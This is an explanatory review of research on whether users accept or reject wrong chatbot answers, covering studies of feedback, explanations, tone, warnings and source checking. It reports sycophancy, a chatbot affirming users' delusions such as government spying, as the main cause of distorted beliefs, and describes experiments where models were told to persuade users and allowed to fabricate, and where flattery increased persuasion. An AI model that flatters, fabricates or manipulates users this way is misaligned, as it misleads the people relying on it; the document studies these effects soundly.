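Instead of running an experiment, researchers can look for false beliefs in users' real conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest.

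One rating, "reality distortion potential", assessed whether a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. The severe level, which covers replies that confirm delusions or provide fabricated information, applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these conversations had only moderate potential, so dividing one rate by the other doesn't give the share of severe cases in which the user was convinced.

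Sharma and colleagues think that 0.048% is probably too low, because people can act on a false belief without ever mentioning it to the chatbot. Rating errors, however, could push the figures up. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on the four-level scale used, this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Because severe cases are so rare, if the model wrongly rated even one conversation in 5,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the 0.076%.

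Neither rate measures belief in factual errors. The most common cause of distortion was sycophancy, in which the chatbot agreed with what the user already thought, for example that the government was spying on them. Fabrication was rare. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs without Claude. Ordinary factual errors are especially easy to miss, because a user who believes a wrong date may say thanks and leave, and a model rating the transcript may not detect the mistake.

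An evaluator could fill some of these gaps by checking the facts in a random sample of conversations and then asking the users, with their consent, about those facts a few weeks later. People who had asked about the same topics but received correct answers could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because chatbots tend to make mistakes on harder questions, whose answers users are also less likely to know already.

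## Testing what makes users accept or reject a wrong answer

A change to a chatbot improves its users' judgement only if it increases their rejection of wrong answers more than their rejection of right ones. A warning that frightened users into rejecting every answer would stop them accepting wrong ones, but it would also make the chatbot useless. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If users accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the gap is 20 points. A change that lowers both figures by 15 points leaves the gap the same, so users are warier but no better at telling right from wrong. That may still be worthwhile where mistakes could do serious harm.

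### Track record and feedback

People might learn from experience which chatbots to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an OpenAI model. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether people had learned from the first four. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

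In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants got a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

| Accepted the wrong fifth answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, advisor right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, advisor wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
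| Hint, advisor right four times | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, advisor wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, it made a large difference. All of these fifth answers were wrong, although the paper's abstract presents the 67% as trust in a helpful model. Two thirds of the people in that group gave up a right answer they had been very sure of. So feedback protects people from a system that is usually wrong, but it can leave them more exposed to the rare mistakes of one that is usually right. Trusting a reliable advisor is still sensible, because it helps on all the other questions.

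Some people would have changed their answer without any advice, because they had been guessing. The researchers estimate the chance of this as

(1 − *c*)/2,

where *c* is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. In the first experiment, people's average confidence on the fifth question was only 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. Even with feedback, 61% of them followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row, or 21 points more than the baseline. In the third experiment the baseline was about 3%, so the 21% in the table is 18 points above it, though that difference was not statistically significant. The two results look very different until one allows for guessing. But the formula is an assumption about how people guess, and a group that answered twice without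 advice would have measured the baseline directly.

The first experiment also shows why an evaluator shouldn't rely on asking people whether they trust a system. In a survey after the last conversation, participants rated the advisor that had been wrong four times in a row at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most had just followed its advice on the fifth question.

The models were not much more persuasive when they argued for the truth, which suggests that people mostly could not sense a bad argument. In the first experiment, people accepted 82% of the wrong fifth answers and 76% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four experiments, in conversations where the advisor's record could not distort the comparison, they accepted 71% of wrong answers and 81% of right ones. This gap grew with how sure people had been beforehand, from an estimated 1 percentage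 point or so for someone who was 50% confident to about 17 for someone who was 90% confident. People often ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is where the gap was smallest.

The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisors. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with human advisors. On the fifth question, people agreed with human advisors on 65% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for the model, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant. The human advisors were other participants rather than experts. They argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

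The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade people and allowed them to make things up, so the wrong answers were not ordinary errors. A chatbot that has made a mistake may back down when a user objects, and even these models sometimes did. In conversations that began with a disagreement, a model's success rate fell from 71% to 8% when it conceded. The acceptance rates therefore probably overstate how often users accept everyday mistakes. The finding that people need feedback to learn is more likely to apply to such mistakes, because it comes from comparing groups that faced equally persuasive models.

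### Explanations

Many chatbots explain their answers. Some models also produce a reasoning trace, the text they write while working through a problem before answering. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations and traces help people spot errors. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for each accurate judgement.

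| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Answer and argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Answer and summary of trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Answer and full trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

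Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Arguments on both sides did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and the lowest false trust. But the paper also states that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, when it was highest among people who saw the answer alone. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, so the gap between the two was as wide as with arguments on both sides.

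The groups were also small. The percentages imply that people who saw the answer alone accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, and those who saw both sides accepted 45 of 96. A difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.156 in the paper's own test). Two other comparisons reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument (*p* = 0.017), and their judgements were more accurate overall than those of people who saw the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons the researchers made on each outcome.

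The best format also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table held for a model that was right 90% of the time. In 1,000 answers, people who saw both sides would accept about 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones. People who saw the full trace would accept 54 wrong answers and reject 225 right ones. Showing both sides would then prevent 7 false beliefs but cause people to reject 66 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

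Showing arguments for and against an answer can make people doubt correct answers, because the model produces objections whether or not the answer is correct. In the paper's example, a calculus problem is answered correctly, and the "against" text lists only mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. When people rated a full trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. People may have called a trace helpful because it had already convinced them, so these figures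 don't show that finding a trace unhelpful improves judgement.

A larger 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, using general knowledge questions, also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) describe this experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, as part of a review of research on whether people notice AI errors while working on a task. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

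### Wording and tone

Hedging is useful when it helps users identify which answers to doubt. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and users reject half of the answers it hedges and none of the others. If it hedges all 100, they reject 5 wrong answers and 45 right ones. If it hedges 20, including 8 of the wrong ones, they reject 4 wrong answers and only 6 right ones.

Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in 2025 suggest the same. People overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' usual explanations. The researchers then adjusted the confidence expressed in the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy, and it helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. The method depends on the model having some internal sign of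 doubt, so it can't help with an error that the model computes as near certain.

Fluent language may also hide errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a research news page, summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. This suggests that an eloquent style can offset the effect of errors on users' ratings. But users' ratings can differ from what they accept, as with the participants who followed an advisor and then rated it unreliable.

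A chatbot's friendliness may also affect whether people accept its wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each chatbot answered three of the questions wrongly. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. In the experiments with persuasive advisors, models that flattered people were also more likely to persuade them, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

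Politeness seems to work differently. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones, and concluded that politeness made people less susceptible. The study usefully measured people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to say yes. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can be polite without being warm. An evaluator who tests "tone" should therefore specify exactly which phrases change.

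### Warnings

General warnings are easy to add, and many chatbots carry one, but they have had little effect in experiments. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data. The 508 participants read the chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and the disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

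In another experiment in the review, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read. Measuring only trust would have made the message look effective.

Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three other measures on 400 people, who received AI advice on logic problems from a law school entrance test and on estimating quantities from images. The measures were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Blanchard and colleagues report that each measure led people to accept wrong advice less often in at least some versions of the task. But the measures generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

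Specific warnings look more promising. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, people who were given descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three different tasks. But a chatbot's owner can write such a description only after finding out where the chatbot fails. It is unclear whether people are naturally more careful with risky subjects, such as medicine, because none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared risky subjects with safer ones.

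### Sources and checking

The evidence on source links seems contradictory. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises research showing that people tend to trust answers with references, even irrelevant or fabricated ones, and that this trust typically falls once people check the references.

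The two findings concern different outcomes, reliance on wrong answers and trust in the output. Both could also be true if links help users who open them and reassure users who don't. An experiment could test this by showing users right and wrong answers with genuine links, irrelevant links or no links, and recording who clicks.

A link is only the start of a check. Leaving aside answers that people reject on instinct, the share of errors that users catch is

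share checked × share of checks that expose the error × share of exposed errors that users then reject.

If people check 30% of wrong answers, half of those checks expose the error, and people reject 90% of the errors they find, they reject only about 14% of all wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, attempted checks, successful checks and reliance separately, because most studies record only reliance. When a new feature fails, researchers can't tell from reliance alone whether people never checked the answers or checked and found nothing useful.

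Two surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues suggest that people often don't check AI output. In one, fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content, and in the other, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Both surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own habits, and the figures don't show whether people check more when a mistake would have serious consequences.

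Yazan and colleagues improved on self-reports by using a browser extension to record the web pages participants visited. Participants could check the chatbot's answers, but many still accepted wrong ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did. Averages are therefore misleading, because a 50% acceptance rate for wrong answers could mean that every user catches half of the errors, or that half the users catch all of them and the rest catch none. Evaluators should report how acceptance varies between people.

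Checking an answer doesn't always help, either. In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may reflect the people more than the sources. Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments in which searching online to assess false or misleading news articles made people more likely to believe them. Fatigue may also be a problem. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and let well-written errors pass.

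Noticing errors doesn't always make people more cautious. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two thirds of the chatbot users among them had noticed hallucinations. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of the loss came from the survey, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. One wrote that after seeing it, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". A survey like this misses the errors that people don't know about.
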